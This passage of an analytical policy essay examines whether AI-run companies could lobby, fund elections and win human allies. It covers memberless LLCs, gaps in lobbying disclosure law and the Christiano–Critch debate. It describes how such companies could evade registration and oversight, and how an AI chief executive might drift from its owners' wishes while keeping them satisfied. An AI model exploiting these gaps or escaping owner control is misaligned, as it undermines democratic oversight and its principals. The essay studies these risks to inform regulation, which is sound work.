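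Bayern also describes ways to reach almost the same result while the company still has members. A founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and resign from both. Or a founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to promise to always vote no. At most 980 could then agree, so the software would stay in control. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked company, but they rarely do.

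The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepts much of Bayern's reading and finds it alarming. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. He thought a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce, because governments don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can easily move to a friendlier jurisdiction. In a newspaper column of the same name, LoPucki (2018) wrote that scholars agree that putting an algorithm in charge of a company breaks no law. Scherer's objections show that he overstated the agreement.

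For lobbying, LoPucki's point about identity matters more than his prediction about crime. An official who received a letter from such a company would see an ordinary business name. Under the uniform act, an LLC has to file little more than its name, its address and the name of an agent who can receive legal papers, and its operating agreement stays private. The Delaware companies that handled super PAC money in 2026 had human clients, but outsiders still struggled to learn what they did. A 2021 federal law would have required most small companies to report their human owners and controllers to the Treasury, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

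The software itself would have no legal status of its own. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that only a legal person can be a principal or an agent. A court would probably treat the software as the company's tool, and a letter it wrote to a senator as the company's own.

### Could it spend money on elections?

In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the government can't stop companies from spending their own money to support or oppose candidates, as long as they act independently of the candidates. An appeals court then struck down limits on gifts to groups that only spend independently, which made super PACs possible. Companies still can't give directly to federal candidates. Companies with federal contracts can't give to super PACs either, which could matter a great deal to an automated company that sold to the government.

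The majority gave two reasons why companies have this right, and they lead to different results for a company without people. The first is that companies are made up of people. Justice Kennedy wrote of "associations of citizens", and Justice Scalia added in a concurrence that the Bill of Rights protects men and women, not "trees or polar bears", but that people may speak together through a corporation. On that reasoning, an LLC with no members has nobody whose rights it can exercise. The second reason comes from *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, a 1978 case in which the court held that the value of speech to the public doesn't depend on whether it comes from a company or an individual. On that reasoning, an advertisement written and paid for by a company without people might still be protected, because voters can learn something from it.

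Justice Barrett raised a related question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. She asked, without answering, whether a platform's owners are still making a protected choice if they leave an AI tool to decide which posts are hateful. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Neither case concerned political spending, where constitutional protection is strongest.

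Most automated companies would avoid the problem by having human owners. Those owners could argue that they had chosen to speak through software, as other shareholders speak through managers they've never met. A company with no members would be the hardest to defend, but it could easily fix this by recruiting a few before it went to court.

Such a company would also face practical difficulties. The Federal Election Commission treats an LLC's contribution as coming from a corporation or from its members, depending on how the LLC is taxed. An LLC with no members has nobody to attribute a contribution to, so it would presumably have to choose to be taxed as a corporation. If it ran its own super PAC, the PAC would need a treasurer and could not legally raise or spend money while that post was vacant.

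The ban on foreign money is the clearest example of a rule that depends on who decides. Federal law bars foreign nationals, including companies formed or based abroad, from spending on any American election. Federal Election Commission regulations also forbid them to take part, even indirectly, in an American company's decisions about election spending. An AI system isn't a foreign national, because it is neither a foreign citizen nor a company. But a foreign owner who instructed the software to support certain candidates would be taking part in the decision. The rule's application is less clear if an American company relies on a model trained by a Chinese developer. Training a general-purpose model years earlier probably wouldn't count as taking part in the company's election decisions, unless the developer had trained it to favour one side.

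The reasoning behind the ban on foreign election spending could help a legislature that wanted to restrict automated companies. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a court held that the government may exclude foreign citizens from "activities of democratic self-government", which include financing campaigns. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision without an opinion. A legislature could argue that software doesn't belong to the political community either. The argument would be strong against a company with no members and much weaker against one owned by Americans.

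### Could it lobby?

The First Amendment protects "the right of the people" to petition the government, and courts apply this right to companies. A leading case arose from the same rivalry between railways and truckers that gave Stigler his best evidence. In the 1950s, a group of eastern railways hired a public relations firm to campaign for laws against trucks, partly through groups that appeared independent. The truckers sued under competition law. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled that competition law did not apply to the campaign, even though it was deceptive.

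The court reasoned that representative government depends on people being able to tell officials what they want, and that officials need the information. A company with no people in it could rely only on the second reason. But that reason could be enough, because officials might well need technical information that only the company had.

The Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Constitution doesn't require officials to listen or reply to people who petition them. The duty to consider comments on proposed rules comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which Congress could change. The act lets "interested persons" comment, and its definition of a person includes corporations and private organisations. An automated company that commented in its own name would almost certainly qualify, even if software wrote the comment, but software that commented under invented names would not.

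### What would it have to disclose?

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact. It excludes anyone who lobbies for less than 20 per cent of the time they work for that client over a three-month period. A contact can be an email, so a machine-written message to a senator's office could count if a human lobbyist sent it.

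The U.S. *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a lobbyist as an "individual", but uses "person or entity" where it covers companies, as in its definition of a client. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an AI system can't be an inventor under patent law because "individual" there means a human being. If courts read the lobbying law the same way, software can't be a lobbyist, however many officials it contacts, and the act's 20 per cent time test wouldn't apply to it.

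The duty to register depends on this definition. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration of lobbyists*, a lobbyist has 45 days to register, and an organisation registers on behalf of any employees who are lobbyists. A lobbying firm must include at least one individual who meets the definition, according to a glossary from the U.S. House of Representatives. A company with no human lobbyist on its staff would apparently have nothing to file, even if its software contacted every member of Congress. Comments on proposed rules are exempt regardless of who sends them.

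But if the company hired even one human employee who met the legal definition of a lobbyist, it would have to register and estimate what it spent on lobbying. Lobbying activities include research and planning for contacts, so the estimate should cover the software's work in preparing the employee's meetings. An automated company could therefore register and send a former Senate aide to meetings, or lobby only by email and avoid registering.

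Human-run firms could also drop out of the register without trying to. Suppose a manager works 40 hours a week and spends three hours talking to officials and six on research and drafting. She counts as a lobbyist because this takes up 22.5 per cent of her time. If AI does the research and drafting and she spends only an hour checking it, her share falls to 10 per cent and she no longer counts, even though she still talks to officials for three hours a week. Large AI developers employ full-time lobbyists and would stay on the register. But the public reports show how much they spend, so if AI makes the work cheaper, a larger campaign could look smaller.

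Other laws include companies from the start, as the table shows.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Would it cover a company run only by software? |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on US federal rules | Interested persons, including companies | Yes, so the company may comment |
| US reports of independent election spending | Anyone, including companies, spending over $250 in a year | Yes |
| US ban on foreign election money | Foreign citizens without permanent residence, and companies formed or based abroad | Only if the company is foreign or foreign nationals take part in its decisions |
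| US lobbying registration | Individuals who lobby for pay, and the organisations that employ them | Probably not, unless a person lobbies for it |
| EU transparency register | People, companies, groups and networks that try to influence EU policy | Yes |

The European Union's lobbying register, set up in its present form by a 2021 agreement between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, covers activities intended to influence EU policy, regardless of how much working time they take. These include answering consultations, running campaigns, and writing position papers or amendments. Registrants must name a person with legal responsibility for the organisation, which would be difficult for a company that had no such person.

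The EU agreement puts less pressure on lobbyists to register. Registration is a condition for certain kinds of access, such as meetings with commissioners, and the main penalty is removal from the register. An automated company that wanted no meetings would lose little by staying out. Fewer lobbyists register under the American law, but its penalties are heavier, with civil fines of up to $200,000 for knowing violations.

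Those penalties may also be hard to apply to a company without people, because fraud and bribery generally require intent, and courts usually find a company's intent in the minds of its employees. Bayern acknowledges that memberless companies might make fraud harder to police for this reason, and leaves the question open. A court could look for intent in whoever set up the company, but that person might have resigned years before the offence.

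### Labels on AI-made advocacy

One remedy would be to require labels on advocacy produced by AI. Legislators have done this mainly for election material and public communication. Since 2019, California has banned using an undisclosed bot to mislead people online in order to influence a vote in an election or sell them something. The law doesn't mention lobbying. In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission decided not to write new rules on AI in campaign advertisements and said its existing ban on impersonating candidates applied to any technology.

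The EU's AI Act goes further. From August 2026, it is due to require anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest to disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A firm with human staff could use that exemption, but a company with nobody to review its text would have to label it. A private letter to a minister would probably escape the rule in either case, because it isn't published to inform the public.

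AI labels would help an official check whether 20,000 letters came from 20,000 writers. They would be much less useful for judging one good technical submission, where the evidence matters more than the author. Dishonest campaigns would leave the label off. As more people write with AI, the label would also appear on letters from ordinary citizens, including those who find writing hard because of a disability or limited English, and officials might take those letters less seriously.

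American courts are wary of forcing speakers to add statements to political messages, but they have been more receptive to rules requiring disclosure of political funding. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld rules requiring those who pay for election advertisements to identify themselves. A requirement to name the company behind a campaign would therefore be easier to defend than one to describe its software, and more useful to officials.

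### Identity checks on comments

After the fake comments on net neutrality, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) issued nonbinding advice to agencies. Its *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) recommended that agencies flag any comment they know to be computer-generated, use a test such as reCAPTCHA to check that the commenter is human, and let people disown comments filed in their names. It also recommended that agencies say so when they rely on a computer-generated comment.

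The recommendation distinguishes checking that a commenter is human from checking who the commenter is. The first check would have obstructed the student who submitted 7.7 million comments in 2017, but it would do less against a firm that paid people to submit stolen names. It has also become less reliable. Researchers at ETH Zurich reported in 2024 that software could solve all the picture puzzles in a widely used version of reCAPTCHA.

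Congress has considered making the check compulsory. The Comment Integrity and Management Act would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human being submitted each electronic comment, and to label mass comments. The committee text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), would also require each agency to have a policy on comments whose substance comes mainly from software, but it wouldn't ban them. A person could pass the check by submitting a machine-written comment, so an automated company might need just one employee to get around it.

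A House committee approved the bill on 22 July by 24 votes to 19, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). Legis1 reports that only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats against. Two years earlier, Representative Jake LaTurner asked the House to pass a previous version under a procedure normally used for uncontroversial bills, as the Congressional Record's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024) shows. The new bill lapses in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

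ACUS is also returning to the subject, and in April 2026 it advertised for consultants to work towards a formal recommendation on processing comments, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *ACUS Update* (2026). ACUS's October request for information covers how agencies collect, share and answer comments, and anyone can respond until 28 December, according to PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026).

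Full identity checks would stop far more fakes than puzzles do, but they would also stop some real people from commenting. A worker who criticises an employer's safety record may want to stay anonymous, and an immigrant may not want to give the government an address. The Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Agencies could instead check identities only when a comment's force depends on who sent it, for example when someone claims to live beside a polluting factory. They could skip the check for an objection to a cost estimate, which can be judged without knowing who sent it. Neither kind of check would affect an automated company that filed good comments in its own name.

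### Denying AI legal personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws would stop the states' courts from recognising an AI system itself as the owner of a house or a party to a lawsuit. They would have little effect on Bayern's LLC, because the company is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would deny AI personhood and forbid an AI system to serve as a company's director, officer or manager. The bill lapses if the legislature hasn't passed it by the end of 2026. Such a law could prevent an openly AI-run company from forming in Ohio, but a company formed elsewhere could still do business there under its home state's rules on management. A company might also comply by appointing a human director who approved whatever the software suggested. Someone would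 have to watch the board at work to distinguish that director from one who takes good advice.

### Withdrawing the power to spend

Campaigners in Montana have tried a broader approach. In 2025 they proposed that the state stop giving companies the power to spend on elections, since companies have only the powers that states give them. The change would apply regardless of who or what ran a company, so regulators wouldn't need to find out. In January 2026 the Montana Supreme Court kept the first version off the ballot because it combined constitutional changes that voters were entitled to decide separately. Its supporters responded by proposing an ordinary statute instead.

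The plan's legal theory has a serious weakness, because the majority in *Citizens United* rejected the idea that a state can demand "the forfeiture of First Amendment rights" in return for the advantages of being a company. Supporters reply that a company hasn't forfeited a right if the state never granted it the power in the first place. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down Montana's earlier ban on corporate election spending without hearing oral argument, so supporters would have to persuade judges that withholding a power differs in substance from taking away a right.

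Even if it survived, the plan would not cover lobbying, which older research suggests is often a better investment than election spending. It would also leave rich individuals free to spend, and the largest named donors to the AI super PACs in 2026 were individuals. Depending on the drafting, it could silence non-profit groups through which people with little money campaign together, and these are among the few organised opponents that automated companies would face.

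### Rewriting the definition of a lobbyist

A narrower reform would close the gap in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Congress could require any company that contacts officials more than a set number of times, directly or through software, to register and name a person responsible for its messages. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for paid lobbyists in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), so this rule would be more likely than a ban to survive a court challenge. It would not affect citizens who use a chatbot to write to their senators on their own behalf.

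The number of contacts would be a better test than spending for whether a company must register as a lobbyist. Under current thresholds, a company that does its own lobbying does not have to register if it expects to spend $16,000 or less on it in a quarter. If an AI-written message cost a dollar to research and send, the company could send 16,000 of them in a quarter without registering. Under a limit on contacts, it could still avoid registering by dividing the messages among many LLCs, each below the limit. Regulators would then have to add up the contacts of companies under common control, which would require knowing who or what controls each one.

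## Would the people who profit from automated companies take their side?

If a government tried to shut down automated companies, shareholders, customers and towns that depend on the companies' taxes would all lose something, and many would probably resist alongside the companies. But people in this position have tended to defend their own income more reliably than the company or industry that provides it, and AI met broad public opposition in 2025 and 2026 despite the investment it brought. All of this evidence comes from companies, charities and governments run by people.

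### What would each group lose?

The table shows what the main groups of human beneficiaries would lose if a government ordered automated companies to stop most of their operations, and how easily each group could organise against the order.

| Group | What it would lose | How well organised it is |
|---|---|---|
| Large shareholders | Much of their wealth | Very well, since they are few and have large stakes |
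| Pension savers | Part of their retirement savings | Poorly, unless their pension funds act for them |
| Customers | Cheap goods, perhaps including essentials | Poorly, unless a company mobilises them |
| Towns and governments | Tax revenue | Well, since they already have staff and access to legislators |
| Remaining staff and contractors | Jobs and contracts | Well where they have unions or trade associations |
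| Charities | Grants | Well, since many already campaign |
| Officials | Budgets, posts and possible future jobs | Very well, since they work inside the government |

Many Americans own shares, but most of them own few. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, 58 per cent of families held shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts, and the median holding among those families was about $52,000. The richest tenth of households own close to nine-tenths of all shares by value. If a halt cut share prices by 20 per cent, a family with the median holding would lose about $10,000, which would hurt much less than losing a salary to the same companies.

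Customers rarely organise themselves, but a company that deals with them every day can organise them. In 2015, when New York City planned to limit the growth of ride-hailing services, Uber added a feature to its app that showed customers the long waits it predicted under the mayor's plan. The city shelved the plan within days. The customers' support only delayed a limit, though, and the city imposed one three years later.

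Local governments can come to depend heavily on a single industry. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that data centres supplied 31 per cent of local revenue in Loudoun County, which has more of them than anywhere else in the world. A typical data centre there employs only about 50 people full time, so the county government has a much larger stake in the industry than local workers do. Loudoun still ended automatic approval for new data centres in 2025, after residents complained. It could do so without losing the revenue from existing ones.

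Former staff might be weaker allies than they appear. In Critch's stories, the companies give the workers they replace "very generous retirement packages". Someone who has already received a lump sum has nothing more to lose from a halt. A company that wanted lasting support would do better to pay monthly or in its own shares.

### Losses for people who never gained

In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) tried to explain why many government programmes seem to do so little for the industries they favour. When a programme begins, the people already in the industry make a large gain. The price of joining the industry then rises to reflect the benefit, so newcomers earn only a normal return. But they would lose heavily if the government ended the programme, so they will fight to keep it.

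*Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (Kay, 2004) gives the example of New York, where the city limited the number of taxi licences. Drivers had spent their savings on licences, and deregulation would have wiped those savings out. Phasing out the limit would not have solved the problem, because nobody wants to buy an asset that is certain to lose value.

Shares in automated companies could work the same way. Suppose a company earns $2 a share each year and investors expect a 5 per cent return, so a share costs $40. Automation then raises the expected profit to $10 a share and the price to $200. The original owner gains $160. A pension fund that buys at $200 earns 5 per cent, the same as it could earn elsewhere. If a new law later cuts profits back to $2, the fund loses $160 a share, though it never shared in the original gain. Giving the company ten years' notice would reduce the loss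 to about $98, because the fund would still collect the higher profits for those years. The fund would have good reason to oppose the law even with that notice.

Tullock was writing about privileges that governments create, whereas automated companies might earn their profits through better production. This difference matters little to a shareholder's politics, because a law that ends the profits causes the same loss either way. This suggests that a government would make far fewer enemies by acting before investors had priced in the profits than by acting after pension funds had bought in.

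The history of taxis shows that the trap can be escaped. Ireland abolished its limit on taxi numbers in 2000, after a court ruled against it and despite drivers' strikes. This is a counterexample to Kay's later view that the harm from such licensing schemes was irreversible. In New York, the price of a licence rose above $1 million in 2014 and then collapsed when Uber and its rivals arrived. Thousands of owners had a strong reason to resist but could not stop the collapse.

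### Bootleggers, Baptists and charities

Some allies of an industry take no money from it. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, points out that both groups supported American laws closing bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists objected to drinking, and bootleggers made money by selling illegal alcohol while their legal competitors were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws, and the two groups didn't need to coordinate or even like each other.

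Yandle used the story to explain why regulation survives, but it can also explain why a legislature might leave an industry alone. If automated companies made medicines very cheaply, patients' groups could sincerely oppose a halt, and their testimony would draw more sympathy than the companies'. Yandle also listed developments that can break up such a coalition, including new technology, changes in costs, and new information that persuades voters they are losing more than they gain. Evidence that the factories were using up drinking water might turn the patients' groups against the companies.

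A company can also fund its "Baptists", the groups that make a moral case for the rules it wants. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) compared grants from the charitable foundations of large American companies with comments on federal rules between 2003 and 2016. The data covered 892 companies that commented at least once, and about 11,000 non-profits that had commented and had received a grant from a corporate foundation.

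A charity was more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company had given it money that year or the year before. On average, a given company and charity had only a 0.175 per cent chance of commenting on the same rule in a given year. A recent grant was associated with an increase of 0.133 percentage points, or 76 per cent of that average. The test compared the same company and charity at different times, so the result can't simply reflect drug companies giving to health charities that always comment on health rules. In the strictest version of the test, grants made the year *after* a comment had no such association.

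The charities' comments also resembled their donors' comments more closely after a grant. Bertrand and colleagues measured this by comparing the words each charity and donor pair used, giving more weight to unusual ones. The increase was small, at about 6 per cent of a standard deviation, and only weakly significant when they compared each pair with itself. They also looked for signs that the charities were using the same vocabulary to argue the opposite case, and found none.

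Officials seemed to pay more attention to companies with such allies. When a recent grant recipient had also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 16 per cent of a standard deviation closer to the company's comment. At agencies that usually name commenters, the company's name came up about a third more often. The company's spending on ordinary lobbying did not explain the pattern. But the measure covers only the agency's explanation, not the binding rule, which Love found often stays the same.

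The grants may have changed what charities said, or companies may have picked charities that already agreed with them and paid for the staff time they needed to say so. The statistics can't fully separate these explanations. Either way, an official who doesn't know about the grant will overestimate how much independent support the company has.

Some cases look much more like bought support. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had received $225,000 from the electricity company Florida Power and Light. In 2014 it filed comments that repeated the company's lobbying material word for word, and state regulators cited them when they cut their energy-saving goals by 90 per cent. In Ohio, a church's congregation marched against an electricity company's plan. The company's foundation later gave the church $100,000, and in the same year the church's leader was the first to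 sign a letter supporting the plan.

Exposure can undo these alliances. When the press revealed that the gay rights group GLAAD had taken money from AT&T before endorsing its merger with T-Mobile, GLAAD's president and six board members resigned. In 2019, the NAACP's national office published a warning to its branches about energy companies' tactics. Most corporate charitable giving seems to have no political purpose. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated that 6.3 per cent of it may be politically motivated, though even that was 2.5 times what companies gave through their political action committees.

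An automated company could use this method with little human help. Its software could read every comment that thousands of charities had filed, identify the charities likely to agree with the company on a coming rule, and send them grants. The charities would still have human staff, who could ask where the money came from and refuse it.

### Alaska's annual cheque

Alaska is the best available test of whether regular payments create a lasting political constituency. The state put part of its oil royalties into an investment fund, and since 1982 it has paid each resident, including children, a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. *The Opportunity Costs of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (Marks, 2017) explains that Governor Jay Hammond wanted the payments to create "a militant ring of dividend recipients" who would stop politicians from raiding the fund.

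Alaskans who received dividends from the state's fund protected it, as Hammond had wanted. In 1999 the state was running large deficits, and its leaders asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services. Clarke, an Associated Press reporter, described the governor signing the bill for the vote alongside lawmakers from both parties and business leaders. The Alaska Division of Elections' *Alaska Special Election Statement in Support* (1999) promised dividends of more than $1,700 for two years, then a dip to $1,300 before they grew again. Voters rejected the plan by 153,996 to 30,994, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*. The vote was advisory, but for years afterwards legislators spent almost none of the earnings on anything except dividends and protecting the fund from inflation.

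The protection weakened when oil prices fell. In 2016 the governor vetoed half of the money for the dividend. In 2017, when the state had a budget of $4.3 billion and revenue of only $1.2 billion, the legislature paid half of what the usual formula called for. This year nearly 600,000 people qualified for $1,000 plus $200 in energy relief, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Prices have roughly doubled since 1999, so $1,200 now buys little more than a third of what voters were defending then.

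Politicians still treat the dividend with care. Persily (2026) complains in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer* that candidates promise bigger payments every election year. Former governor Bill Walker, who made the 2016 veto, ran again this year. Stone (2026) reports in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program* that Walker wanted to end the dividend with a final payment of $10,000, which would cost $6 billion for 600,000 people. Such a buyout is one way out of Tullock's trap, because the government compensates the people who would lose.

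The most important detail for automated companies is that Alaskans were defending a dividend that comes from a diversified investment fund and would continue for a long time if oil production stopped. They also regard the money as theirs. In a survey reported by BIEN, a network that studies and promotes basic income, 84 per cent agreed that residents were entitled to an equal share of the fund's earnings. People who see a payment as their own property may feel no gratitude to the company it originally came from. Alaskans did vote by about 58 to 42 per cent in 2020 against higher taxes on the largest oil fields, but the dividend may have had little to do with it, because the oil companies had spent heavily on that campaign and many voters were worried about jobs.

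The design of the payment also affects how long people will defend it. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, would have given each Alaskan a certificate to a share of future oil royalties, which they could sell. Anyone who sold would have had no further reason to defend the royalties. An annual payment that nobody can sell gives every resident a lasting stake. An automated company that wanted political support would therefore have reason to prefer yearly payments tied to its profits over a gift of shares.

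### Governments that live on the proceeds

Alaska's government also benefited from oil. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980, when oil supplied nearly 90 per cent of its revenue. Marks argues that this gave legislators and voters less reason to control spending, since most of the money didn't come from people's wages.

Political scientists call a government that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue a rentier state. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to push governments in that direction. States have historically built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers, and a government funded by AI profits would need them less. It would also have a direct interest in keeping automated companies running, because a halt would leave it unable to pay its staff. Those staff would have their own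 reason to support the companies. Tullock observed that civil servants whose wages rise with oil money can go on benefiting for a generation, because they are hard to dismiss.

The evidence on oil states is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make governments less democratic. Norway kept its income tax and value-added tax when its oil money arrived, so it could save the oil money. By 2017 Norway's fund held about twice as much per person as Alaska's and had never paid a dividend. A government could save its revenue from automated companies while other taxes still funded its spending, and could then keep running if the companies were halted. This would be much harder if few people still earned wages to tax.

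### Would one recipient vote for a halt?

Suppose automated companies pay $10,000 a year to each of 20 million people in a country of 100 million. Everyone in the country also faces some risk that the companies will do serious harm, equivalent to a loss of $1 million per person. Halting the companies would end both the payments and the risk.

A selfish recipient compares their $10,000 annual payment with their own expected loss. If the harm has a 0.5 per cent chance of happening in a given year, that loss is $5,000, so the recipient wants the companies to continue. A public-spirited recipient wants them to stop, because the expected harm to everyone is $500 billion a year and the payments total only $200 billion.

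| Yearly chance of harm | Selfish recipient | Public-spirited recipient | Selfish person with no payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Continue | Continue | Halt |
| 0.2% to 1% | Continue | Halt | Halt |
| Above 1% | Halt | Halt | Halt |

The small chance of casting the deciding vote, say one in 10 million, doesn't make a selfish person favour the companies, because it reduces the value of the payment and the value of avoiding the harm equally. It does make voting hardly worth the trouble for that person. At a 0.5 per cent risk, the selfish recipient's vote is worth a twentieth of a cent. The public-spirited recipient's vote is worth $30,000 to the country as a whole, which is a good reason to learn about the issue and turn out. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan (2007) used a similar argument to explain why people vote at all.

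Someone who sells their shares, or a charity that returns a grant, is certain to lose the money but barely changes the risk from these companies. Many people might therefore keep taking the companies' money while voting against them, so the number of shareholders or customers a company has is a poor guide to how many political allies it has.

In the example, if everyone voted selfishly, the companies would lose by 80 million votes to 20 million. They could change this by paying more people. If they paid everyone $10,000, selfish and public-spirited voters alike would want a halt only if the risk exceeded 1 per cent a year. The example leaves out cheap goods, which would have a similar effect by giving everyone something to lose.

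The result also depends heavily on how people value the harm. American regulators typically value preventing one death at around $13 million. If the harm were death, as in Critch's stories, a selfish person receiving $10,000 a year would want a halt once the annual risk passed about one in 1,300. Anyone who seriously believed in the danger would find $10,000 too little. The companies would have the best chance of keeping support if people doubted the danger, and recipients might be especially willing to doubt it. Late in Critch's story 1c, when people depend on the companies for survival, the calculation changes again because a halt could itself be fatal.

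### Shareholders are citizens too

A rising share price doesn't always make a shareholder better off. One reply to Critch's post described a company that raises its value by poisoning its shareholders or the society they live in. A company can also make money by trapping customers, some of whom own its shares, or by destroying a competitor that its shareholders also own. People who own shares through a broad pension fund are especially likely to both profit from a company and be harmed by it in these ways.

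Christiano asked why an AI chief executive loyal to its shareholders wouldn't warn them of the danger. Critch replied that the board would already have told it to check in less often, because the meetings were slowing the company down. Every board would want the others to slow down, but none could risk going first. If that is right, shareholders could have good reason to support a law that slowed every company equally, even while they urged their own to go faster.

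The people who lose their jobs could also outnumber the people who gain. American workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, according to Kulveit and colleagues, and far more households live on wages than on dividends. If automation moved much of that income to shareholders, most of it would go to the richest tenth. Displaced workers may not organise, since Olson named the unemployed as one of the groups that rarely do. But they can vote without organising, and they would have less to lose from a halt than almost anyone.

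### Opposition in 2025 and 2026

In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, before AI had displaced many workers, 50 per cent of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 10 per cent said they were more excited than concerned. Many of the concerned respondents presumably used AI and owned shares in the companies that sold it, which suggests that people who benefit from an industry do not necessarily support it.

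Data centres drew the most organised opposition, because they gave people a specific building to oppose. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted 7–0 against a $3.6 billion data centre project after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. The council in Chandler, near Phoenix, rejected another by the same margin that December, although the former senator Kyrsten Sinema had urged it to approve. The Tucson developer, however, then pursued its project outside the city. A town that refuses a data centre also gives up only future revenue, whereas a town that already depends on the taxes would have to cut services if it lost them.

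Local anger became a national issue in 2026. Sledge writes that outrage over data centres and the threat to jobs grew as the AI super PACs retreated from contested races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told him the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

This opposition was aimed at AI developers and human-run data centre companies, which had offered most people little. A data centre's neighbours may get noise and higher electricity bills, while the profits go to shareholders elsewhere. No AI company was paying the public a regular dividend or giving away houses, as the companies in Critch's story 1d do. The public's hostility in 2026 is therefore good evidence that investment and tax revenue alone don't win people over, but weaker evidence about how they would respond to a company that paid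 them directly.

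## Would automated companies lobby together, and could people's own AI match them?

Shareholders may want a law that slows every company down but own a company that lobbies against it. Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch debated a broader version of this problem in 2021, in the comments on Critch's production web post. They disagreed about why AI-run companies would harm their own owners. Neither wrote about lobbying, but their arguments help predict which laws an automated company would oppose and whether other companies would join it.

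### Why would a loyal company harm its owners?

Christiano accepted that competition would push companies to automate, trade quickly and reinvest most of their profits, but he didn't see why profits would stop reaching shareholders. If a company's AI wanted what its owners wanted, it could grow about as fast as its rivals and still hand over its resources when the owners needed food or clean air. An AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would also have every reason to tell the board. Christiano concluded that the AI systems in the stories don't do what their owners want, and that the events described are dangerous only to that extent.

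Critch replied that the owners would gradually give up control themselves, as each board cut back its meetings with the AI chief executive to keep up with rivals. The AI might warn that fewer meetings would make its decisions suit the board less well, but the board would tell it to go ahead. Critch also warned against treating an almost perfectly loyal system as a perfectly loyal one, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

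Christiano thought an AI that keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants is clearly disloyal. He also thought loyalty would cost a company very little. He estimated that an investor who saved 95 per cent of their income while others saved 99 per cent would lose about half of their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the loss is smaller, at about 31 per cent. Critch was more worried about the early years, when companies that ignored human values could quickly outcompete the rest.

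Much of the disagreement is about how much speed a company loses by consulting its owners. A major law takes months or years to pass, so the AI could ask the board for its position and lose hardly any speed. Critch's argument fits minor provisions better. A company that lobbied on thousands of lines of the tax code would probably let its software choose the positions, because no board would want to discuss them all.

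### A rule that binds everyone

Suppose a law would require every company to hold the board meetings that Critch describes. Each company's owners give every outcome a score that counts both profit and safety.

| The company's choice | All rivals hold the meetings | All rivals skip them |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the meetings | 8 | 3 |
| Skip the meetings | 10 | 6 |

Without the law, a company does better by skipping the meetings whatever its rivals do, so they all skip them and score 6. The law would raise every score to 8, so a company whose AI served its owners would support it. Supporting the law wouldn't put the company behind, because it could keep skipping the meetings until its rivals had to hold them too. Critch similarly says in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* that persuading his whole group of walkers to skip the restaurant can be easier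 than persuading one of them.

Lobbying may also be the legally safest way for companies to agree to slow down. Critch mentioned that competition law could hinder a bargain between boards, since a private agreement to limit production could be an illegal cartel. But under the Supreme Court's *Noerr* decision, which arose from the railways' campaign against trucks, competitors can jointly ask the government for a law that restricts them all.

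A loyal AI could still do a lot of damage to the law. Each company does best, scoring 10, when the law binds only its rivals. If a campaign for an exemption costs half a point and succeeds half the time, it brings an expected gain of one point, so every company has reason to try. If they all succeeded, they would be back at 6, minus the cost of their campaigns. The companies would then be running Critch's race in the legislature, even though every AI had served its owners faithfully. Lobbying also seems to work best on narrow provisions such as exemptions.

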